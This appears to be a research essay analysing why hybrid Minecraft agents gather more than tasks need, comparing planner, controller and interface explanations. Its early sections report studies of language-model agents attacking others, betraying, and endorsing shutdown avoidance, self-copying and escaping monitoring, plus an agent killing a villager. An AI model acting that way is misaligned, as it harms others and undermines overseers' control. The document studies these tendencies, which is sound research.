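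In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials with the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt described the situation as a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked in half with the default prompt and none with the game prompt. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually shared its energy. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials for each model and prompt. GPT-4o would then have attacked five times with the default prompt and once with the game prompt, and chance could explain much of that difference.

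Even at face value, the attacks are weak evidence about surplus gathering, because an agent about to starve needs the energy. The game prompt is also the better comparison for Minecraft, where the planner is told it is playing a game. The prompts in *BAR*, for example, begin by telling the language model it is a helper in Minecraft.

The type of training might matter too. In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He, Yuexin Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, which are goals that help in reaching other goals. Their test, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written scenarios on topics such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself and escaping monitoring.

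In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran the same test on Qwen3, a family of open models with differently trained versions. A second language model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour. The main variable was a short instruction added to the prompt, either to put finishing the objective first and keep control of the resources needed for it, or to be transparent and accept being overridden.

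| Qwen3 version | Rate with the first addition | Rate with the second |
|---|---|---|
| Small, trained to follow instructions | 71.83% | 4.23% |
| Small, trained for long reasoning | 81.69% | 9.86% |
| Large, trained to follow instructions | 81.69% | 2.82% |
| Large, trained for long reasoning | 73.24% | 4.23% |

Changing the prompt moved the rates by about 70 points or more. The difference between the two kinds of training was at most ten points, and with the first addition it changed direction between the small and large models. So for these models, a sentence in the prompt mattered far more than whether the model had been trained for long reasoning. Hoscilowicz didn't run the test without an addition, so the figures don't measure what the models do by default. The scenarios also don't include stockpiling as a category, and an answer that endorses a behaviour is weaker evidence than an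 agent that carries it out.

Prompts had a similar influence on the GPT-4o agents in Zhang and colleagues' simulated community. Betrayal correlated positively with instructions that emphasised power as a value (0.87) and negatively with instructions that removed it (−0.87).

On this evidence, language models sometimes take what a task seems to require even when the rules forbid it, but there is little sign that they take things they have no use for. In Minecraft, nobody owns the trees, and chopping them down is the intended way to get wood. A planner with this tendency would have no obvious reason to tell the controller to gather more wood than the recipe calls for.

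### Comparing a plan with the recipe

The main objection to using these studies is that none involves a Minecraft planner or controller. A model deciding whether to take from another team's budget is weighing a rule against a goal, whereas a Minecraft planner that writes "mine 3 logs" is mostly doing arithmetic, often with the recipe supplied. Lee and colleagues class JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 and Optimus-2 as agents that have the true recipes from the start. BAR's prompts include the recipe for the requested item, though not for the things needed along the way.

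The quantities in BAR's prompts are easy to check because the paper prints the prompts in full. Most contain the same worked example, a plan for collecting three pieces of stone. The plan lists three logs, nine planks, two sticks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe. A wooden pickaxe requires at least three logs, so the example has no surplus logs.

Any wrong quantity in BAR's examples is too low. The prompts show other planning methods how to recover from failure by including a first attempt with only two logs. Two logs make too few planks for the pickaxe, so the corrected plan adds one more.

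People wrote these examples, so they don't reveal what a language model would order if left to itself. They do reveal what the model sees before it writes a plan, and JARVIS-1's plan for shears suggests that planners copy such numbers. The other published plans have a similar problem, as a comparison of their log counts shows:

| Plan | Likely source of the number | Logs ordered | Logs required |
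|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, three stone | Researchers' example | 3 | 3 |
| BAR, failed first attempt | Researchers' example | 2 | 3 |
| JARVIS-1, shears | Prompt example, plus 1 after a failure | 4 | 3, or 4 with fuel |
| XENON, iron sword | Researchers' starter plan | 7 | 3, or 4 with fuel |
| Optimus-2, diamond pickaxe | Recipe graph | 9 | 3, or 4 with fuel |

The extra wood in the Optimus plans may have come from a person's arithmetic rather than a language model. Lee and colleagues gave XENON three human-written plans to start from, in a format borrowed from the example plans released with Optimus-1. The iron sword plan calls for seven logs and 21 planks, the same amounts that appear in the Optimus-2 illustration of that task. Even if the agent needed 21 planks instead of 11, six logs would be enough.

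The human-written plans don't consistently gather extra materials, either. The diamond plan correctly lists the three iron ore needed for an iron pickaxe, but its steps mine only two. This looks like careless copying. Given the missing ore, the seven logs shouldn't be taken as evidence of a preference for stockpiling.

BAR's test results come closest to checking the plans that language models write themselves. Three experienced players agreed on a correct plan for each of 53 tasks, and the researchers scored how many steps in the model's plan matched the players' step at the same position. With GPT-4 as the language model, BAR matched 87.9% of the steps on stone tasks and 85.6% on gold tasks. After one round of practice in the game, these figures rose to 92.3% and 86.4%. A step that calls for too much wood lowers the score as much as one that calls for too little or comes in the wrong place.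 GPT-4 is several generations old, so a current model would presumably do better.

In none of the five plans in the table did a language model have the right recipe and still order more than it called for. That doesn't rule out the planner view, since five plans are very few and most of their numbers didn't come from the language model. But the best-documented excess looks like bad data that the planner passed on. Correcting the recipe table would fix that excess, but it wouldn't fix a tendency to acquire more than the task needs.

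### Ordering extra as insurance

A planner might also order more than the recipe requires because the controller is unreliable. This concern is reasonable, since *MrSteve* reports that in one experiment STEVE-1 did worse than a controller with better memory, even with optimal subgoals. The paper identifies the controller as the bottleneck in this type of agent.

A simple calculation shows when insurance of this kind makes sense. Suppose a task needs $r$ logs and the planner orders $n$. The controller delivers each log with probability $q$ before time runs out, independently of the others. The chance of getting enough is

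$$P(\text{enough}) = \sum_{k=r}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}.$$

With $r = 3$ and $q = 0.8$, an order for three logs is enough 51% of the time, an order for four 82%, and an order for five 94%. With a perfect controller, where $q = 1$, an order for three always works and every extra log is waste. (Real failures aren't independent, since an agent stuck in a hole gets no logs at all, but the direction is the same.)

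The calculation leaves out the option of trying again. If the agent is still in a forest and the planner can check the inventory, it can order another log when one is missing, so there is little point in gathering extra. Extra logs are more useful once the agent has dug down to look for iron, because going back for wood means climbing out again.

An order meant as insurance should therefore shrink when the controller becomes more reliable, when a replacement is close by, or when the agent already has spares. If the planner orders ten logs under all of these conditions, the order isn't insurance. A single plan can't show whether an order is insurance, because "mine 5 logs" looks the same with or without a reason behind it. Any explanation the planner writes may help, but how the number changes with the circumstances is better evidence.

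XENON has an explicit rule of this sort, although the rule is mainly meant for cases where the recipe is unknown. XENON normally has to discover recipes by trial and error. If every way of obtaining an item keeps failing, it treats its list of materials as wrong and replaces it with a guess based on similar items. The new list requires each raw material in a quantity equal to twice the value of a revision counter, so the amounts rise with each wrong guess. Once the counter passes three, the list requires eight of every resource XENON has ever used in crafting.

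A fixed formula, not the language model, sets these quantities. XENON drops the extra as soon as it obtains the item, because it then replaces the guess with the amounts the game actually used. The fourth log that JARVIS-1's planner added for the shears is similarly justified, because the furnace had run out of fuel.

The controller also limits how much extra material is worth ordering. Lee and colleagues varied the scale of the orders and measured how many recipes XENON learned correctly. With STEVE-1 as the controller, XENON learned fewer recipes when the usual scale was halved or doubled, because the smaller orders were often too small to work and the larger ones gave STEVE-1 too much to collect. The scale made little difference in a text-only version of the game, where every action succeeds.

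They also tested ADAM, an earlier agent that they adapted for comparison. ADAM assumes that a new item may require every resource it has used before, so it tries to gather a large amount of each one before every attempt. This deliberate rule is the clearest example of excess gathering that starts in the planner. With a competent hand-written controller, ADAM learned about 60% of the recipes. With STEVE-1 it learned about 10%, fewer than a simple baseline that never corrected its guesses, because STEVE-1 couldn't collect that much. An agent's final inventory may therefore understate how much its planner requested.

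### When the planner chooses its own tasks

So far, the user has set the task and the recipe has fixed how much is enough. Some agents also set their own tasks, as JARVIS-1 does during practice, which makes surplus harder to measure. If the planner decides to collect 64 logs and the agent collects 64, the usual formula gives a surplus of zero, because the planner set the requirement. The sensible fix is to measure surplus against the user's request. Anything the agent gathers for its own task then counts as surplus unless it also serves the user's task.

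The designers' rules leave little room for an acquisitive tendency in self-proposed tasks, although these would be a natural place for one to appear, since nothing in the recipe limits them. In XENON, ordinary code again chooses the task. It selects only items that the agent has never obtained and whose materials it classes as already obtainable. Among those, it prefers the items it has revised least often, and then the ones with the fewest ingredients. Every practice episode also begins with an empty inventory. An agent that follows these rules will collect many kinds of item but has no reason to build up a large stock of any of them.

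A better test would let the language model choose freely and see whether it keeps gathering after it has plenty. Masumori and Ikegami came close to such a test in the less extreme part of their simulation, where food was available and the agents had no assigned task. Once GPT-4.1-mini agents had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, they mostly stayed put. GPT-4o agents kept moving around the grid, even though moving used twice as much energy as staying still. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o-mini, most agents reproduced as soon as they had about the 150 units of energy required, but a substantial minority saved up much more first.

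Those savings are the most suggestive sign of voluntary accumulation in any of these studies. But an agent that spends 150 of its 151 units on reproduction is one step from death, so holding a reserve may just be prudent. GPT-4o also used up energy by wandering, which suggests it wasn't trying to hoard it.

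## The case that the learned controller is the source

A controller can gather too much even when the plan calls for the right amount. In JARVIS-1, STEVE-1 receives an instruction to chop down trees but not the number of logs, so how long it chops depends on its training and on whatever ends the subgoal. According to the controller view, the controller learns gathering habits in training that persist regardless of the plan. Correcting the plan would then do little to reduce the surplus, and a similar surplus should appear with any planner that uses the same controller.

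Most of the evidence comes from VPT, the model from which STEVE-1 was fine-tuned. VPT plays Minecraft without subgoals, so no planner can be responsible for what it gathers.

### How VPT learned to play from video

Baker and colleagues wanted VPT to imitate people in online videos, but the videos don't show which keys the players pressed. So the researchers paid contractors to play while software recorded every key press and mouse movement. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers the player's action at each moment of a video. This is easier than choosing what to do next because the model also receives the frames that follow. If a block cracks and disappears, the player must have been hitting it. The model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it hadn't trained on.

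The online videos came from searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". Filtering cut about 270,000 hours to 70,000 hours of clean survival play. The inverse dynamics model filled in the missing actions, and VPT then learned from the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.

Some contractors were told to collect as much wood as possible, but the main VPT network never trained directly on their recordings, so these are a less likely origin for a wood-chopping habit than they first appear. The recordings were used to train the inverse dynamics model, which learns to recognize chopping on screen but not when to chop.

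The treatment of idle time is a better candidate. Players do nothing in 35% of frames, and early versions of VPT exaggerated this, often standing still more than 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues fixed the problem by removing idle frames from the data. Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues did the same with their recordings for *STEVE-1* (2023). Both networks were therefore trained on few examples of a player who has finished a job and is waiting, which might make them more likely to keep chopping, though neither paper tests this.

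Left alone for an hour, VPT chopped trees, picked flowers, hunted animals and took rare items from village chests. Baker and colleagues then trained copies of it on two narrower sets of recordings, again by cloning, and compared what they collected and crafted with the original:

| Recordings for the extra training | Logs | Planks | Crafting tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos of players starting a new world | 4.3 times as many | 6.1 times | 2.5 times |
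| Contractors building a house in 10 minutes | 7 times as many | 59 times | 213 times |

The original VPT averaged 0.19 crafting tables in an hour, so 213 times as many would be about 40. Contractors averaged 5.44, and a player who carries a table needs only one. The house builders started in a new world each time, and many began by making tools, so a network that copies their first minutes for a full hour may keep repeating those steps. OpenAI also notes that this version sometimes searched villages and raided their chests.

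The house builders gathered and crafted in bulk because they were building with wood. The network copied the bulk crafting but rarely built anything like a house. It had received no reward for any item, so imitation alone can produce large amounts of gathering and crafting that serve no task. The extra crafting tables wouldn't appear in JARVIS-1 or the Optimus agents, which craft through game commands, but a similar tendency to gather logs could.

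### What the diamond pickaxe reward paid for

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning to train the new-world version to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The agent played about 1.4 million episodes and earned points for each item on the way. These are the most relevant rows of the reward table:

| Item | Rewarded up to | Points for each |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 |
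| Crafting table | 1 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 |
| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 |
| Diamond | No limit | 8/3 |
| Diamond pickaxe | No limit | 8 |

The agent earns little for each item that players gather in bulk, because otherwise it might pile up planks and never make the crafting table. It earns an eighth of a point for each log, up to eight logs. Five logs provide enough wood for everything on the list, so the agent can earn three eighths of a point by gathering logs it doesn't need.

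The agent rarely took the three extra logs described in the first section. The discount on delayed rewards may explain why. Each frame of delay reduced a reward's value by 0.1%. Three logs take at least nine seconds, or 180 frames, so cutting them first reduces the value of all later rewards by about 16%. The extra logs are therefore worth collecting only if the later rewards total less than about two points after discounting.

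*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports that the trained agent begins very consistently, by going to the nearest tree, chopping four logs and starting to craft. A diamond pickaxe takes three logs, or four with fuel, so this is close to the minimum and far below the nine in the Optimus plan. The reward-trained version of VPT is therefore economical with wood, at least at the start, even though reward training sounds like the part of VPT's history most likely to produce hoarding.

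*MineDreamer* (2024) reports that the reward-trained version collects more wood than the earlier versions when it starts in suitable terrain. That doesn't contradict the four logs, because an agent can collect more than a less skilled agent without collecting more than it needs.

The diamonds are a better reason for suspicion. Baker and colleagues left them without a limit on purpose, so that the agent would continue mining after its first diamond pickaxe. If a planner asked a controller with this history for three diamonds, the controller might have learned to want a fourth. However, the agent found diamonds in only about 20% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 2.5%, so it had little practice at continuing afterwards. (Contractors with the same goal found diamonds in 15% of episodes and made the pickaxe in 12%.)

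The reward was only part of what the agent learned from. Baker and colleagues also penalised it for drifting away from the network it started as:

$$L = \rho \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{pt}, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{pt}$ is the frozen starting network, $\pi_\theta$ is the network in training and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. KL, which is also used in GOAP's training, grows when the network in training gives a low probability to something the frozen one would often do. $\rho$ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of roughly 4,000 rounds of training, which would leave it at about 0.03.

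Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It probably lost the skills it needed later before it could be rewarded for using them. The penalty preserves both skills and useless habits, and it has the most influence when the reward doesn't favor any particular action. Baker and colleagues intended the agent to do what the starting network would do when all actions seem equally valuable. A habit of chopping beyond the eighth log could therefore survive training, since it would only waste time.

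### Whether STEVE-1 is a reward-trained controller

Lifshitz and colleagues trained STEVE-1 by imitation, although its ancestor VPT is best known for making a diamond pickaxe after training with rewards. They labelled recordings of play in hindsight. They chose a moment between 15 and 200 frames ahead as the goal for all the frames leading up to it, then chose another moment for the frames after that. If a player walks to a tree, breaks a log and turns to dig, the first goal might be the moment the log breaks. The network learned to predict the player's actions given the goal, with no reward for reaching it.

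With this method, the goal label changes as soon as the recording reaches the goal, so STEVE-1 never trains on a situation in which it has achieved the goal and should stop. The goals are also at most ten seconds away, and Lifshitz and colleagues point out that longer tasks fall outside what STEVE-1 trained on. Chopping three logs takes nine seconds, not counting any walking. If a planner leaves "chop a tree" in force for a minute, STEVE-1 is outside the conditions it trained on and would naturally keep chopping, which produces surplus wood.

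Reward could still have influenced STEVE-1 indirectly:

| Part of STEVE-1's training | Influence of reward |
|---|---|
| Training method | None, since it predicts recorded actions |
| Contractor recordings, 39 million frames | None |
| Recordings of VPT agents, 15 million frames | Some, since two of the five agents had reward training |
| Starting weights | Sources disagree |

For each episode of the VPT recordings, Lifshitz and colleagues randomly chose two of five VPT versions and switched between them at random. They avoided pairing the two reward-trained versions, which behaved much alike. If they chose the other pairs equally often, a reward-trained version was in control for about a third of the VPT frames, or around a tenth of all the data.

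The contractor recordings came in equal parts from building a house from scratch, building one from random starting materials, and making a diamond pickaxe. About two thirds of the human play that STEVE-1 imitated was therefore house building, and the house-building version of VPT was the one that made crafting tables in large numbers.

The starting weights might matter more than the data. Lifshitz and colleagues trained STEVE-1 with about 1% of the compute used for VPT, and they suspect that most of STEVE-1's abilities come from VPT. To check, they trained four versions from different starting weights. The version that started from random weights could collect dirt but never learned to find and chop trees. The other three started from the original VPT, its new-world version and a reward-trained version. The one that started from the reward-trained version generally did best, and was noticeably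 better at crafting and chopping trees.

It isn't clear which of these the main STEVE-1 model started from. *GROOT* (2023) reports that STEVE-1 started from the new-world version, which had no reward training, while *MineDreamer* reports a reward-trained start. The settings Lifshitz and colleagues list give only the network's size, which fits both. Until this is settled, calling STEVE-1 "reward-trained" would overstate what is known, but "trained by imitation, partly of reward-trained agents" is accurate for either start. Some later controllers, including the one in HiSTEVE 1.0, received reward training of their own.

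An experiment in Crafter, a simpler game modelled on Minecraft, shows more clearly how far a starting network's habits carry over. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes a controller built like STEVE-1. Its researchers kept the planner and the later training the same, changed only the network the controller started from, and ran 100 episodes per task:

| Starting network | Iron pickaxe | Iron sword | Diamond |
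|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on gathering | 11% | 6% | 0% |
| Trained on survival | 28% | 34% | 3% |
| Trained on a mixture | 44% | 46% | 7% |

The researchers attribute the mixture's success partly to gathering's "inventory-acquisition bias". This resembles the controller view, in which a tendency to acquire items comes from early training and persists through instruction training. But the researchers measured success rates, not how much the controllers gathered beyond what they needed. The controller that started from gathering alone did poorly, and we can't tell from the success rates whether it wasted time collecting or lacked other skills.

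### How VPT behaves in unfamiliar situations

*GROOT* gives the most direct support for a fixed habit. It reports that the reward-trained VPT began by looking for trees and preparing to mine diamonds wherever it was placed, and that it had lost most abilities not needed to get diamonds. If STEVE-1 inherited even part of this behaviour, it might wander towards trees whenever a subgoal only weakly influenced its actions.

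Jucys and colleagues tested the same kind of agent more closely. In one trial, they gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table at the start of the episode. It ran around, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse cursor, dropped them and went to find trees.

The agent threw away the wood it had in order to carry out its usual opening, which fits the controller view, but this behaviour was rare. It happened on the first attempt, before the researchers had started recording, and they needed more than 500 further episodes to see it again, which puts the rate below 0.4%. In most of the other episodes, the agent recognised that it could skip the first step, crafted with the logs and got on with the task, which is evidence against a rigid habit.

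The trial is also an imperfect test of whether the agent gathers more than it needs. A crafting table takes one log, and the agent needed at least two more for the rest of the chain, so it had to chop more later anyway. Even in the odd episodes, it was replacing logs it had dropped, not building up a stock. Jucys and colleagues suggest that dropping the logs put the agent back in a familiar situation, since it nearly always starts with an empty inventory.

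This trial was meant to show what makes VPT stop gathering wood. It might stop after chopping for a while, or on seeing the top log of a tree from below. The trial didn't settle the question, but VPT's memory covers only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, and four logs take at least 12 seconds to chop. VPT therefore probably relies on the carried items shown on screen, the state of the tree or some trace of earlier frames. If it relies on the tree, a taller tree could lead it to collect more logs even if the agent's needs haven't changed.

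In another trial, the researchers gave the agent an iron pickaxe and placed it in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond earned about 20 times as many points as a log. The agent went for the tree in the first episode and the diamond in the second. Two episodes with opposite results provide almost no evidence about its preferences, and the researchers describe these behavioural trials as "anecdotes and not as proof of some mechanism of behavior".

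Their most alarming result comes from a contrived scene in which invisible barriers held a villager, one of the game's human-like characters, in place beneath leaves and logs. The villager's brown clothes looked something like a trunk. In roughly 30% of episodes, the agent punched the villager to death, which takes around 20 blows. When villagers could move freely, the agent sometimes attacked them too, but they ran away and it gave up.

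A dead villager yields no wood, so the attack adds nothing to the agent's surplus, but it shows that the chopping routine can start from a visual cue and continue for many seconds without producing a log. Mistaking a villager for a tree is a different error from misjudging how many logs are enough, which is what surplus gathering would be, and an agent could make either one without the other. Jucys and colleagues also tried letting the agent attack only when it assigned that action a probability of at least 99%. With this change, the agent left the villager alone and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass.

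All of these trials used one trained copy of VPT, and a copy trained from different random starting weights might behave differently. The researchers also tried STEVE-1 briefly and easily got it to chop village houses. Since the houses contain wood, a controller told to get wood might treat them like trees.

### Paying an agent for every item

If training creates gathering habits, rewarding items directly should create strong ones. Another group of researchers fine-tuned the reward-trained VPT with one point for each common item, such as wood or dirt, five for each less common item, such as coal or planks, and 25 for each rare one. Since a log makes four planks, cutting one log and crafting it into planks earned 21 points. The agent received nothing for eating, sheltering or avoiding damage. Because a dead agent collects nothing, the researchers wanted to know whether it would learn to stay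 alive anyway.

The agent gathered both common and rare materials well but kept dying from hunger and the dangers of the night. Without reported counts, the comparison with the original VPT is only qualitative. Collecting items was also the whole task, so the gathering isn't surplus in the usual sense.

In a second experiment, they tried to teach VPT to make an iron sword in five stages, each with rewards for different materials. Whatever settings they chose, the agent either kept to its old behaviour or began to wander randomly. They concluded that VPT might contain a mesa-optimiser, a process that forms inside the network during training and pursues its own goal. On this reading, VPT failed to learn from the new rewards because it was still pursuing a goal it had learned earlier. This would be a much stronger version of the controller view, because it would explain VPT's behaviour by a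 goal rather than a habit.

There are simpler explanations than an inner goal for why the network barely changed. One is that it had little training. Each stage ran for 10,000 game steps in ten copies of the game, which makes about half a million frames over the five stages. Baker and colleagues used 16.8 billion frames, more than 30,000 times as many.

Weak exploration is another explanation. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the agent tries at least occasionally, and making an iron sword by chance is very unlikely. The researchers acknowledged this. Even in Baker and colleagues' much larger experiment, the original VPT never learned to smelt iron, probably because it was too unlikely to try smelting. The version with extra new-world training learned to do so under the same reward.

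The two kinds of failure also match what the drift penalty would produce. A strong penalty holds the agent to its old behaviour, and a weak one lets it forget its skills.

The most telling evidence is the researchers' third experiment, which rewarded a VPT agent with the same history for staying alive and exploring, and heavily penalised it for dying. The agent learned to avoid monsters and other hazards and to find new areas. If a fixed inner goal had blocked the iron sword training, it should have interfered here too. The difference between the experiments makes more sense if learning depends on how directly the reward reinforces behaviour the agent already tries. Survival was much harder to learn in the item experiment because eating food now only leads to reward through items collected much later. With the discount Baker and colleagues used, a reward five minutes away counts for about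 0.25% as much as an immediate one.

These results don't rule out a mesa-optimiser, but they can be explained without one. Stronger evidence for one would be an agent that finds a new way to reach its old goal when the usual way is blocked, such as taking wood from a chest when there are no trees.

### What STEVE-1 gathers under an unrelated instruction

The strongest evidence against the controller view comes from STEVE-1. Lifshitz and colleagues gave it instructions such as "break a flower" or "go swimming" and counted the logs, seeds and dirt it collected in two and a half minutes. They compared ten episodes for each instruction with 110 episodes of the new-world version of VPT, which received no instruction. STEVE-1 collected less of an item than VPT did when the instruction was unrelated to that item, but far more when the instruction asked for it, including 4.9 times as much wood and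 75 times as much dirt.

STEVE-1 collected fewer logs when told to "break a flower" than when given no instruction. If it gathered wood out of habit regardless of the planner's instructions, it should have collected at least as many. It can evidently stop gathering wood when given another task, so the simplest version of the controller view is wrong.

The result is also compatible with a weaker version of the claim. It compared two differently trained networks, and STEVE-1 also used a step that amplifies the instruction and pushes the agent away from its default behaviour. Lifshitz and colleagues found that without this step, STEVE-1 often ignored the instruction and acted on its earlier habits. So the habits seem to have survived the training, and the amplification step seems to have suppressed them.

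STEVE-1 also mixed up some instructions. Lifshitz and colleagues reviewed the videos by hand and found that it broke wood more than leaves. When shown a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal of any kind and punch that. After enough training, when told to build a tower, it sometimes gathered logs and then built a small one. Here the controller seems to collect materials in advance, which the previous section treated as the planner's job. But the clip that specified the goal showed a tower made of logs, so STEVE-1 may have been reproducing what it saw.

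The experiment also doesn't test the situation that matters most for surplus, in which the controller is told to chop a tree when it already has enough logs. That instruction points towards more chopping, whereas an instruction to swim gives the controller something else to do. Collecting little wood when told to swim doesn't show that the controller would stop chopping once it had enough.

### Whether a habit counts as an acquisitive tendency

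A controller that keeps chopping because its training never taught it to stop has no plan for the extra logs, and it could hardly form one with a memory of only a few seconds. One could object that an acquisitive tendency requires some foresight, and that calling a reflex acquisitive overstates its intelligence.

Under the definition in the first section, the gathering only has to persist when it is useless or penalised, so a habit can qualify without foresight. If an agent cuts down a forest to make one pickaxe, the result for its user is much the same whether the cause is habit or foresight. A definition based on foresight would also be hard to apply to a controller, which produces no written plan to check.

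Even so, VPT hasn't been shown to meet the standard. It usually used the logs that Jucys and colleagues supplied, and it normally moved on after chopping four. The house-building version, which made dozens of crafting tables, comes closer, but it had no task that could make a table unnecessary and faced no penalty for making them.

Foresight matters more for the AI safety worry about resource acquisition. An agent that gathered resources for their general usefulness would protect what it had, look for substitutes when the usual source ran out, and stay alive to use its stock. VPT occasionally threw its logs on the ground, and the agent rewarded for every item never learned to eat. Their behavior looks much more like routines from training than attempts to build up resources.

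## The case that the interface is the source

A hybrid agent can gather too much even if its planner specifies the right amount and its controller follows instructions well. Suppose the planner writes "mine 3 logs", but the interface passes on only "chop down trees" and a timer keeps that instruction in force for a minute. The controller will chop for the full minute, even if it already has 3 logs. According to the interface view, surplus comes from information lost in this way between the two networks. If that is right, changing a subgoal's wording, encoding or stop condition should change the surplus even if both networks stay the same.

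### How text reaches STEVE-1

STEVE-1 never receives the planner's words directly. Lifshitz and colleagues describe a conversion in three steps:

1. MineCLIP turns the instruction into a vector. It learned from web videos and their transcripts to give similar vectors to a text and a clip that match.
2. A small network called the prior takes the text's vector and predicts the vector that MineCLIP would give to a video of the same activity. This is the goal embedding.
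3. The controller adds the goal embedding to the features it extracts from each frame.

The last step is a single line of arithmetic:

$$x_t \rightarrow x_t + W z + b$$

Here $x_t$ stands for the features of the current frame, $z$ is the goal embedding, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers learned in training. The controller receives the same $z$ at every frame until the interface replaces it.

Conditioning the controller on video instead of text saves a great deal of labelling, because recordings of play don't come with instructions. The controller's training used no text. Lifshitz and colleagues relabelled recordings in hindsight, using a moment at most 200 steps (ten seconds) ahead as the goal for the frames before it. The goal embedding is MineCLIP's vector for the 16 frames that end at that moment. Only the prior needed text. To train it, the researchers labelled 2,000 clips by hand, less than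 half an hour of play in total, and used MineCLIP to find about 50,000 more text-clip matches automatically.

The short horizon was deliberate. In tests with gaps of up to 400 steps between a frame and its goal, the controller performed best at around 200 steps and worse beyond that, probably because actions have less to do with a goal that is further away.

### What the goal embedding leaves out

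A 16-frame clip lasts 0.8 seconds and breaking one log takes three seconds, so no clip can show a player cutting three logs. At most it can show a player hitting a trunk with a small "3" next to the log icon at the bottom of the screen, and the controller receives frames of only 128 by 128 pixels. The goal embedding can therefore represent chopping, but there is no reason to expect it to include a reliable count.

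The vector also leaves out the purpose. "Chop a tree" produces the same kind of vector whether the wood is for a pickaxe or a house, so the controller can't work out how much wood is enough. The vector has no stop condition either, because the clip shows the activity under way or just completed, not what should follow.

The controller can follow a goal clip very literally. Lifshitz and colleagues noticed that when a clip showed a player hitting a block without breaking it, STEVE-1 avoided breaking blocks. Many of the automatically matched clips had this problem, so they shifted each one slightly later, to a point where the block was more likely to break. The encoding describes an activity in enough detail to distinguish hitting a block from breaking it, but it doesn't describe a request for three logs.

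A number in the text might still survive the conversion, because MineCLIP does most of the language understanding. When Lifshitz and colleagues removed every instruction containing "dirt" or "dig" from the prior's training, STEVE-1 could still follow instructions to get dirt. MineCLIP may likewise have learned something about numbers from its transcripts, but the prior then has to express "3" as a feature of a 0.8-second video. The published experiments don't include the obvious test, which is to compare "get 3 logs" with "get 30 logs".

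### Guidance

The step that amplifies STEVE-1's instruction and keeps VPT's habits in check is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generators. During training, Lifshitz and colleagues left out the goal embedding 10% of the time, so that the same network could also act without one. During play, the network computes a score for each action both ways and combines them:

$$\text{score} = (1+\lambda)\, f(o, z) - \lambda\, f(o)$$

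Here $f(o, z)$ is the score given the recent frames $o$ and the goal $z$, $f(o)$ is the score without the goal, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the guidance. In terms of probabilities,

$$p_{\text{guided}}(a) \propto \frac{p(a \mid o, z)^{1+\lambda}}{p(a \mid o)^{\lambda}},$$

so an action gains if the instruction makes it more likely and loses if it was likely anyway.

An invented example with only two actions shows how strong the effect is. Suppose the network has a 60% probability of attacking when given the instruction and 40% without it. With $\lambda = 0$, the probability stays at 60%. With $\lambda = 6$, the value Lifshitz and colleagues used for text instructions, it rises to 99.5%.

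With the best guidance settings, STEVE-1 collected 15 times more wood and 7.5 times more dirt than it did without guidance, even though its training was the same. Changing the guidance setting, a single number in the interface, therefore affected the amount of wood more than most changes of controller have.

This is an improvement in following instructions, and the instruction in these runs was to collect the item, so none of the extra wood counts as surplus. But guidance could increase surplus once the agent has enough. The reward-trained VPT that Jucys and colleagues studied usually cut four logs and then started crafting. If the network behind STEVE-1 has a similar tendency to move on, it would appear in $f(o)$, the part that guidance subtracts. Stronger guidance would then weaken that tendency for as long as the instruction was "chop a tree". Nobody has tested this, though it would take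 only a few runs with a full inventory and different values of $\lambda$.

### Wording

The text itself also affects how much STEVE-1 gathers. Lifshitz and colleagues gave it five instructions and counted the dirt it held after two and a half minutes of play, or more exactly the most it held at any point:

| Instruction | Blocks of dirt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
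| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| Five phrases about dirt and digging in a row, one of them "gather a ton of dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

With the longest instruction, STEVE-1 collected almost three times as much dirt as with "get dirt". The wood results make it less likely that the words "a ton of" in that instruction caused the increase. The longer wood instruction, "chop down the tree, gather wood, pick up wood, chop it down, break tree", included no amount, and STEVE-1 still collected 1.6 times as much wood as with the short version. Piling up related phrases probably produces a goal embedding that represents the activity more clearly, so the controller spends more time on it.

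The amount a hybrid agent gathers can therefore depend on differences in phrasing that are irrelevant to the planner's goal. If two planners each set a subgoal of three logs and a timer ended it, the one with the more vivid phrasing would end up with more wood. Designers can also influence the amount unintentionally. The sample code in CraftJarvis' *Tutorial* on running STEVE-1, from the research team behind JARVIS-1, sends the words "mine log" with a guidance strength of 4. A developer who copied it would partly determine the gathering rate, through both the wording and the guidance strength, without choosing a quantity.

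### When the instruction changes

STEVE-1 on its own struggles with tasks that take several steps, so Lifshitz and colleagues gave it two goals in a row. Each goal was a short video clip rather than text, and stayed active for 1,500 steps, or 75 seconds. One task was to collect dirt and then build a tower, and the other was to collect logs and then craft planks. The agent built a tower in 50% of attempts and made planks in 70%, compared with almost none when it received only the final goal.

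In the planks task, the agent began collecting logs at once and kept going until the goal changed, though a single log would have been enough to make some planks. It then quickly turned the large number of logs it had collected into planks.

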